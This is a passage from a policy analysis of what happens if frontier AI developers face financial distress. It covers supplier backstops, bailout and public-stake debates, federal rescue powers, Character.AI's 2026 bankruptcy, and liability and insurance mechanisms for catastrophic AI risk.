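Some of Anthropic's suppliers have already promised support. In October, Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion. If Anthropic stops paying, the new company can sell the equipment, and Broadcom will make up the difference between the sale price and 72.5 percent of what is still owed.

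If Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion, the difference between the sale price and 72.5 percent of the outstanding amount ($29 billion). The lenders would lose the other $11 billion. Anthropic would get nothing, since this backstop protects its lenders.

Broadcom has also agreed to help Anthropic itself by letting it cover some lease payments with up to $42 billion of convertible notes issued to Broadcom. The interest rate rises from 9 percent to 13 percent if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, which would increase yearly interest on the full amount from $3.8 billion to $5.5 billion.

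Grandhi points out that Amazon is Anthropic's investor, lender, supplier, customer and competitor. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud. Companies with so much at stake would probably offer help long before the Treasury did. But a fall in demand for AI would hurt the suppliers too. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, told Fortune that supplier guarantees may make individual lenders safer while concentrating the risk elsewhere in the financial system. A supplier that took over a developer would have no special duty to keep the developer's safety staff.

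### The backstop dispute

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. She cited AI's economic importance and the need to stay ahead of China, according to Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. Such a government guarantee would protect the lenders first, but it would also let the company borrow more at lower interest rates.

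Friar withdrew the remark within a day. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't rescue companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and pointed out that the United States had at least five major frontier companies. He argued that if one failed, others would take its place.

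The dispute drew attention to a letter that OpenAI had sent the White House science office on October 27, about a week before Friar spoke. In it, OpenAI asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and electrical equipment, and to provide grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers in the supply chain. Altman distinguished between supporting American chip factories, which he favoured, and guaranteeing OpenAI's own data centers.

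Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that critics were wrong to treat such proposals as requests for a bailout. He is mostly right, because a guaranteed loan to a transformer factory wouldn't pay OpenAI's wages in a crisis. But OpenAI would still have benefited from a tax credit for data centers, which would lower its costs as well as its competitors'.

Leicht also doubts that OpenAI's main aim was ever a rescue. A company gains from looking too big to fail even if it never asks for money, since lenders feel safer and politicians hesitate to withdraw other kinds of support. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowed more cheaply for years because lenders believed the government would rescue them. Sacks's refusal weakened that belief about OpenAI. A few weeks later he wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and that "a reversal would risk recession". Refusing to save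 one company is consistent with wanting to prevent a general slump, but lenders might reasonably have wondered which he would put first in a crisis.

### From a guarantee to a public stake

In 2026 the discussion moved from what the public might pay to whether it might own a share of the developers. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a share in the growth AI produces. In July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. Under the plan, all the leading American developers would put the same share into a common fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake* describes the talks as "conceptual" and adds that the plan might need an act of Congress.

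OpenAI would donate the shares to the US government instead of selling them, and the stake under discussion ranged from 1 to 5 percent, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Anthropic reportedly wasn't part of the talks, though it had separately suggested a public wealth fund. Neither OpenAI nor the administration had announced a deal by late November, when President Trump was musing publicly about a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia. "Maybe I should do it," he told the New York Post, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

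A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, which Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) covered in June, would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a public fund. A seven-member commission would oversee the fund, which would make direct payments to the public as its holdings grew. The government would also get voting rights and board seats in the companies. The Congressional Research Service warned that companies or shareholders could challenge the compulsory transfer as unconstitutional, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026).

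### Let it fail, or keep it alive?

Sacks's argument for letting a developer fail depends on the number of competitors, and Leicht adds other reasons. Much of the investment in AI still consists only of promises to buy chips or build data centers. Other companies could use the existing data centers and hire the engineers. Few people work for OpenAI, and most live in California, where neither party needs to fight for votes. The carmakers the government rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many more people, in politically important Michigan.

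This is convincing if one company fails through its own mistakes, but less so if the whole industry slumps, and Leicht himself finds it hard to see how OpenAI could collapse without the rest of the industry collapsing too. Competitors could serve the failed company's customers within days, but they would have no duty to guard its models, which leaves part of the safety problem unsolved.

The best argument for a rescue is national security. In 1971 Congress guaranteed $250 million of bank loans to Lockheed, an aircraft maker that the military needed, after the Senate approved the plan by a single vote. Lockheed survived, and the guarantee didn't cost taxpayers anything. A frontier developer might also run systems for the military, and foreign spies would want its model weights. Leicht expects a crash to undercut this case, because people would ask why such an important technology hadn't earned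 enough money. But a model that finds unknown software flaws would still be dangerous in an attacker's hands even if its developer couldn't pay for its data centers.

The security argument justifies much less than a rescue of the whole company. Suppose guarding the models and keeping the people who understand them means paying 500 staff $1 million a year each, plus $500 million for computing. These figures are invented, but the total of $1 billion is about 1.4 percent of what Anthropic must pay for its commitments in the next year. A government could pay that and let shareholders and lenders take their losses.

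### Refusing in advance

The Open Markets Institute, a research group that campaigns against corporate concentration, wants politicians to rule out a rescue in advance. Matthew Scherer, who wrote its report, argues that governments usually justify bailouts by saying that a company is too important to fail, or that it is basically sound but was hit by an outside shock. He thinks neither applies to AI. He says the industry is neither vital to the economy nor strategically important, and its collapse wouldn't spread as a bank's would, so the government should deal with the consequences in other ways.

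Scherer has a strong argument about moral hazard, since a refusal to rescue a developer can only make investors more careful if it comes before they invest. His claim that AI isn't strategically important is much harder to defend when governments are restricting access to models because of what they can do in a cyberattack. His comparison with banks is partly right, because AI developers have no depositors who could withdraw their money within days. But his own figures show how widely losses could spread. About 60 percent of Americans own shares, and in March 2026 eight technology companies, most of them deeply involved in AI, made up 36 percent of the value of the S&P 500 index.

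House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution along similar lines on October 29. The draft text in Casar (2026) opposes emergency lending, guarantees or public investment to save insolvent AI companies or financial firms that have lent to them. It calls for AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy and for executives who broke the law to return their gains. The government would help workers and pension holders instead. Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) lists the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, among the endorsers. But the measures the caucus lists are all economic, and none covers who would guard a bankrupt developer's models.

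The resolution has no legal force and does not change the laws on bankruptcy or federal assistance (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Casar wants a vote early in the next Congress. Waters is likely to chair the House Financial Services Committee by then, which would put her in a strong position to press for it (Manríquez, 2026, *‘Let Them Fail’*). In the Senate, Schiff (2026) wrote in November that "No AI company is too big to fail", and he also planned a resolution (Charles, 2026, *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message*).

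Some conservatives agree. Townhall's *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (2026) argues that investors look harder at a company's plans when they don't expect a rescue, and urges Republicans to oppose bailouts too. It also opposes the public stake in OpenAI, because a government that owns part of a company will be reluctant to let it fail.

It is unclear whether anyone would believe a promise not to rescue AI developers. Casar's resolution warns that an AI crash could have consequences as serious as those of 2008, and Congress would find it hardest to refuse help in a crash that bad. A nonbinding resolution gives investors some information about what the next majority thinks, but a frightened majority could still change its mind over a weekend.

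Critics on the left think the government is already helping the industry in less visible ways. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer use law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or protection from competition. They classify a bill to speed up energy and data center permits as a covert bailout. That definition is too broad, because faster permits help healthy companies just as much as failing ones. Their point is stronger for the White House's request in November that agencies limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, because limiting liability moves losses from the developer to the people its models have harmed.

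### What a 5 percent stake does to a safety decision

A public stake is easier to justify than a free guarantee, because if taxpayers are likely to bear some of the losses anyway, they should get some of the gains. The government bought 9.9 percent of Intel, the chipmaker, for $8.9 billion in August 2025. By late October 2026 the holding was worth about $41 billion, down from a peak of $61 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Intel is an imperfect comparison, though, because its regulators don't have to decide whether its next product might help someone attack a power grid.

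OpenAI was valued at $852 billion at the time of the talks, so a 5 percent public stake would be worth $42.6 billion. If a safety rule made OpenAI test each model for a few extra months, and this cut the company's value by a tenth, shareholders would lose $85.2 billion. The public's share of that loss would be $4.26 billion, which is about $12.50 for each American and more than 400 times CAISI's yearly appropriation.

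| What the public has | Value before the rule | Loss from the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of OpenAI | $42.6bn | $4.3bn |
| 50 percent, as under Sanders's bill | $426bn | $42.6bn |
| Future corporate tax on OpenAI's profits | about $226bn | about $23bn |

The last row assumes that investors have valued OpenAI at what its future after-tax profits are worth today, and that the company pays the full 21 percent federal tax on those profits. On those assumptions, the government already stands to lose about five times as much in tax as it would lose on a 5 percent stake. A defender of the stake could therefore argue that it adds little to a conflict of interest the government already has with every profitable company.

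The tax loss is spread over decades, however, and no official has the job of preventing it. Once OpenAI's shares trade publicly, a government stake would have a daily price, and somebody in the government would have to explain any fall. If the rule lowered the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by half a percentage point, it would save $5 billion in expectation, more than the $4.3 billion lost on the stake. But the saving wouldn't show up in the fund's accounts, so the official who supported the rule would appear only to have lost money. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe the same problem in teachers, who neglect creative thinking when they are paid for test scores.

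A stake in one company adds another problem, because the government would gain from rules that hurt that company's competitors. If suspending an Anthropic model sent customers to OpenAI and raised OpenAI's value by 2 percent, the public's shares would gain about $850 million. A fund that held equal shares of all the developers would mostly remove that incentive, but it would lose money on any rule that slowed them all. Non-voting shares would keep the government out of company decisions, but its financial incentives would be the same.

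Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market research group, said of government stakes in companies that "the referee now has a personal stake in the teams", according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. In OpenAI's case, the same official is involved in both the stake and regulation. Altman discussed the stake with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Discusses Giving Trump Administration 5% Ownership Stake in Company*, and Lutnick's department had shut off Anthropic's newest models in June. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would also decide whether to suspend a model.

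### The powers that exist

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve lend to companies other than banks in an emergency, as it did to save the insurer AIG in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act later restricted this power, so the Fed can now lend only through a program open to a broad group of borrowers, with the treasury secretary's approval. Borrowers must be solvent and offer enough security to protect taxpayers. The Fed's rules require at least five eligible borrowers and prohibit programs designed to save particular companies from bankruptcy. Five frontier developers might just meet the minimum, but a program that existed to save OpenAI would still be prohibited. The Fed could more easily support the whole corporate debt market, as it did in 2020, and some of that help would reach the developers' suppliers and lenders.

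Dodd-Frank also created a resolution regime, under which the treasury secretary can place a failing financial company under the control of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The FDIC can borrow from the Treasury to keep essential services running while it closes the company. The regime covers banks' parent companies and other companies that earn at least 85 percent of their revenue from financial activities. OpenAI and Anthropic earn theirs by selling access to models, so it doesn't cover them, however much they have borrowed.

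The Defense Production Act gives the president more options. The president can make a company put government orders first, and can offer loans, guarantees and advance purchases for goods that national defence requires. A large order for computing or model access could keep a developer going for some time. But Congress has to provide the money first, and most of the act expires unless Congress renews it. The act doesn't let the president run a company, and its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, without relying on any statute, the Supreme Court made him return them.

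The government can also buy shares, and it has recently done so without asking Congress. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in these deals, though 22 of the deals had only been announced. The Intel purchase would be hard to repeat for an AI developer. The government funded it with $5.7 billion of grants it had awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA*. Anthropic and OpenAI have no comparable unpaid grants. A Senate defence bill would give the Pentagon clear authority to buy stakes, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries.

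Legal limits on a rescue matter less when the government already has money available. In December 2008 the Senate blocked a bill to rescue General Motors and Chrysler, but President Bush lent them money anyway from a fund Congress had created for financial institutions. That fund has closed, so saving a large AI developer today would probably require a new vote in Congress. The government might be able to provide a few billion dollars quickly under existing powers, but Anthropic's commitments for the next year alone are $70.7 billion.

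### What nobody can do now

No American authority can put a frontier developer into conservatorship. If officials learned that a developer would run out of money in a month, they couldn't replace its managers, stop its dividends, or make it set aside wages for the people who guard its models. The government could block a sale to a foreign buyer on national security grounds, but it couldn't make an American buyer keep the safety staff. Without a rescue, the company would go into ordinary bankruptcy.

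Safety officials might not know that a developer is heading for financial trouble. Britain's trade department had no right to inspect British Energy's accounts, and neither New York's AI office nor CAISI has a right to inspect a developer's. Officials can read Anthropic's filings, as anyone can, because securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their finances, but they have no such source for OpenAI.

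Safety regulators would also have no formal say in a rescue. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon or the Federal Reserve would negotiate it, and none of the powers they would use requires them to consult a safety regulator. The White House Accord doesn't fill this gap, since its measures are largely voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes. Officials could still attach safety conditions to a loan. A developer that needed the money would accept almost anything, so without a formal say, safety regulators may miss the strongest bargaining position they will ever have.

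Anthropic's own safeguards would also weaken if it couldn't pay its debts. Its seven founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust will elect most of its board. Both arrangements protect the company's mission from shareholders who want faster profits, but they protect it much less from creditors, who would gain influence over the company and may see little reason to fund safety research.

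## Character.AI's bankruptcy: safety duties and damages after a company fails

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under a judge's supervision while it reorganises its debts or sells itself. Character Technologies is not a frontier developer. Its users talk to invented characters, and the worries about it concern children and private conversations rather than weapons or cyberattacks. But it owns AI models, and state officials were trying to make it safer when it ran short of money.

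### What Disney would take

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, and it still had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. Families had sued, alleging that its chatbots led their children to self-harm or suicide, and the company agreed to settle several of those cases early in 2026.

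The state cases continued. In January, Kentucky became the first state to sue an AI chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Its suit accuses Character.AI of putting engagement ahead of children's safety and seeks money and a court order. Pennsylvania sued in May over a chatbot that allegedly posed as a psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Before the bankruptcy filing, the company's banker approached 28 possible buyers. National Law Review reports that they liked the product, but the lawsuits and regulators put them off.

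Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's technology. The deal would not include the app, the finished conversational models, the training data or the users' data. Disney had also hired some of Character.AI's staff, and agreed to lend them back so that the platform could run safely for a limited time, according to PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026). The bankrupt company therefore depended on a buyer for some of the people who knew how to run its service.

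### Orders survive better than debts

A bankruptcy filing immediately halts most lawsuits and debt collection against the company. This automatic stay stops the quickest creditors from taking everything. The company's property becomes an "estate", which its managers must run for the benefit of the creditors as a whole.

An exception in 11 U.S.C. 362(b)(4) lets a state continue a case that enforces its regulatory powers, and enforce the judgment unless it is for money. Kentucky can still seek an order requiring the company to change the app. It can also try to prove that the company owes penalties, but it has to wait with the other creditors to collect them.

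The exception applies even when obeying the state is expensive. In *Penn Terra* (1984), Pennsylvania wanted a bankrupt coal-mining company to repair the land it had mined. The repairs would use up money that creditors wanted, but the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges let the state enforce its order because the state was trying to prevent future harm, not collect a debt.

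The same court went further in *Torwico* (1993), where New Jersey had ordered an electronics manufacturer to clean up a continuing environmental hazard. The court held that this duty wasn't a bankruptcy claim, so the company couldn't settle it for a fraction of its cost as it could an ordinary debt. The Supreme Court had reached the opposite result in *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985) because the polluter had lost control of the site and the state could get only money from him. A safety order is therefore most likely to survive bankruptcy while the company can still carry it out.

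A sale complicates this, because afterwards the old company may have cash and no app. Bankruptcy judges can approve sales of property "free and clear" of earlier claims. When TWA's assets were sold, the employees' discrimination claims did not pass to the buyer. But a buyer is still liable for what it does after the sale, so Disney would have to obey the law in any chatbot it built. Neither rule clearly settles whether an order specifically against Character.AI would bind a buyer. National Law Review notes that injunctions don't automatically transfer with software, and that Kentucky has asked for one that would cover the company's successors.

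### The fight over the rest of the company

Character.AI had voluntarily restricted what minors could do on its platform. Two days after the bankruptcy filing, forty attorneys general warned the court that a buyer could reverse those restrictions, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They set nine conditions for a sale. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's 48-page draft contract included none of them.

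The first bidder for the platform, a one-day-old company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, offered $10 million in cash plus assumed liabilities. The contract named no investors and allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn, according to International Business Times UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. The sale involved the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

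The judge ordered the appointment of a privacy ombudsman to advise on the sale, but gave the ombudsman a narrower role than the states wanted (Sullivan, 2026, *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy*). The states also relied on 28 U.S.C. 959(b), which requires a bankrupt company to manage its property in compliance with state law (Athrappully, 2026, *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*).

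At the auction on December 1, Smirks and Pangs raised its bid to $24.7 million in cash, or more than $32 million with other benefits. The accounts and data of under-18 users will not be transferred with the platform, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). So excluding the children's data did not deter every buyer.

The buyer does get the AI models. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, points out that the company trained models on users' conversations, and that deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. The states had also asked the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive data from the sale, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data.

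A hearing on both sales is scheduled for December 7 and 8. On December 3 the states and the ombudsman asked to delay it by a week, according to Geoghegan (2026), in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

### A thought experiment: a frontier developer in the same court

In a hypothetical case, the developer of one of the best models files for Chapter 11 in Delaware. The figures that follow are invented, but part of the legal situation is real. Eight states sued OpenAI in October for penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). In a bankruptcy, the states would have to wait for the penalties, but their case for safeguards could continue.

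The model's weights would be among the estate's most valuable assets. Bidders would want to examine the model before paying, and each inspection would give someone a chance to copy it. If the weights are worth $2 billion and lose half their value every three months as competitors release better models, they are worth $125 million after a year. If guards, engineers and computing cost $1 billion a year, that amount would cover about six weeks of protection. Creditors would then have little reason to keep paying for it, although the model could be as useful to an attacker as before.

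Deleting the weights would cost little, but the managers couldn't easily destroy an asset that still had a buyer. A regulator with the legal power to order the weights guarded or deleted would have a good argument under *Penn Terra*. The Supreme Court held in *Midlantic* (1986) that a bankrupt estate can't abandon dangerous property in violation of laws that protect public health. Both cases depend on a law that already requires the company to act.

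Security and monitoring staff would start leaving as soon as they doubted they would be paid. Dick (2026) notes that an AI company's value can depend on unfinished technology and the people who know how to develop it, so creditors would probably pay to keep the researchers. They would gain less from keeping the people who watch for misuse. A bankrupt company usually borrows to stay open, and the new lender approves its budget, so a bank could end up deciding how many people monitor the model. Once the monitoring staff had left, a safety order might turn into a debt, as in *Kovacs*, because the state could only hire someone else to do the work and bill the company.

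Customers who had built products on the model would want it kept running. Creditors would too, as long as it earned more than it cost to run, and cutting the monitoring would lower that cost. Shutting the model down would cut off those customers and, as with British Energy's reactors, end the income that paid the remaining staff.

A foreign bidder might offer the most. In the bankruptcy of the children's reading service Epic, a subsidiary of the Chinese company TAL Education won the business for $95.1 million in 2025, according to ElevenFlo. If a foreign bidder offers $9 billion for the developer and an American one offers $6 billion, the creditors may prefer the foreign bid even with a 40 percent chance that the US government blocks it. If they would get $4 billion after a blocked sale, their expected return from the foreign bid is $7 billion (0.6 × $9 billion + 0.4 × $4 billion).

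Whether the present AI rules and proposals would help depends on who holds the model:

| Rule | Bankrupt developer | Buyer that only runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Still bound, with lighter duties once revenue falls to $500m or less | Apparently outside the main duties, though a change of owner requires a new registration |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed), ordinary duties | Still bound | Apparently outside |
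| FRONTIER Act, suspension order | Bound | Bound |
| EU AI Act | Bound while it offers the model in the EU | Probably bound if it offers the model there under its own name |
| White House Accord | Voluntary promise | No promise |

Even where the developer has safety duties, it could rewrite its own safety framework to fit a smaller budget, and in New York it would only have to publish its reasons.

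Large American banks must write plans for their own orderly failure, known as living wills, and regulators can reject a plan that wouldn't work. New York's act doesn't require AI developers to write one. Its office could probably require one by regulation, and the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could perhaps add it to the minimum requirements for frameworks. A useful plan would specify who takes custody of the weights and when they must be deleted. It would also need money for the guards' wages, set aside out of the lenders' reach, and neither office clearly has the power to require that.

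### When the damages exceed the company

Character.AI's two sales would bring in $44.7 million in cash. At its reported rate of loss, the company would lose $21 million to $24 million, about half that sum, between the bankruptcy filing and the planned closing on December 31. After secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy were paid, people with unpaid claims for past harm would share what remained with the other creditors.

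A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause also has too little reason to prevent it. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company that cares only about money will buy a precaution if it costs less than

(the reduction in the chance of a disaster) × (the damage or the company's assets, whichever is smaller)

Suppose a developer with $50 billion of assets can spend $100 million on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The precaution saves the public $500 million a year in expectation, but it saves the developer only $50 million, because the developer can't lose more than it has. So the developer doesn't buy it. It would still spend the right amount on preventing a $10 billion accident, so its incentives are weakest for the largest harms, which are the ones frontier safety laws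 are about. Some developers care about more than money, and managers would lose their jobs in a bankruptcy, so real behaviour may be better than this.

Law professor Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for advanced AI, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it had been careful. Victims would not have to prove what a careful developer would have done, which nobody knows yet. But strict liability doesn't help victims recover more than a company has, so Weil also proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become disasters, which the developer would pay while it still had money. Juries would have to judge how close each accident came to disaster, however, and a very large award could itself bankrupt the developer.

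Compulsory insurance puts the insurer's money at risk as well as the developer's. With $50 billion of cover, the two would together lose $100 billion in the disaster, so the precaution would save them $100 million a year, just enough to pay for it. This works only if the insurer can see the precaution and lowers the premium for it. If the insurer can't see it, the developer pays the same premium either way, and cover for smaller accidents may make the developer less careful than before.

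Cristian Trout argued in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) that frontier developers should bear strict but limited liability for catastrophes and be required to insure against it. Trout expects their insurers to behave like nuclear insurers, who model accidents, inspect plants and press for stricter regulation. But nuclear insurers pool their capacity, so none loses business by being thorough. If insurers compete instead, one that pays for expensive research on AI risk may see its rivals use the results for free. Abraham and Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), doubted that insurers generally do much to make their customers safer.

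Insurers have also been retreating from AI risks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than the $500 million of cover that each large American nuclear site must buy under the Price-Anderson Act. A month later the newspaper reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Insurers can pay for one very large loss at one customer, but a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers on the same day. A law that required $50 billion of cover now might stop development, because nobody would sell that much.

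Catastrophe bonds could raise money from other investors, who put cash into a trust and earn a high return but lose the cash if a defined disaster happens. Daniel Reti and Weil have proposed them for extreme AI risks in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. The money would still be available if the developer went bankrupt, whereas an insurance policy can lapse if the developer stops paying premiums. But the whole catastrophe bond market was only about $60 billion at the end of 2025, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors like those bonds partly because a hurricane doesn't usually move the stock market, but an AI disaster might.

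In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposed that the government cover what private insurers can't and charge developers a compulsory fee based on their risk. Experts, including the developers' own, would estimate the risks, with rewards designed to encourage honest answers. In the example above, the state would take on the $450 billion that the developer can't cover, for $900 million a year, or $450 million with the precaution. The developer would then buy the $100 million precaution. But if the experts' estimate were ten times too low, the precaution would cut the fee by only $45 million. Together with the $50 million from its own reduced risk, the developer would save $95 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so it would not buy it.

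The United States has a state insurer of this kind for terrorism. Insurers stopped covering terrorism after September 11, 2001, and in 2002 Congress required them to offer that cover again and promised to share their largest losses. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. If Congress did the same for AI, developers might get their cover back without the risk-based fee that gives them a reason to be careful.
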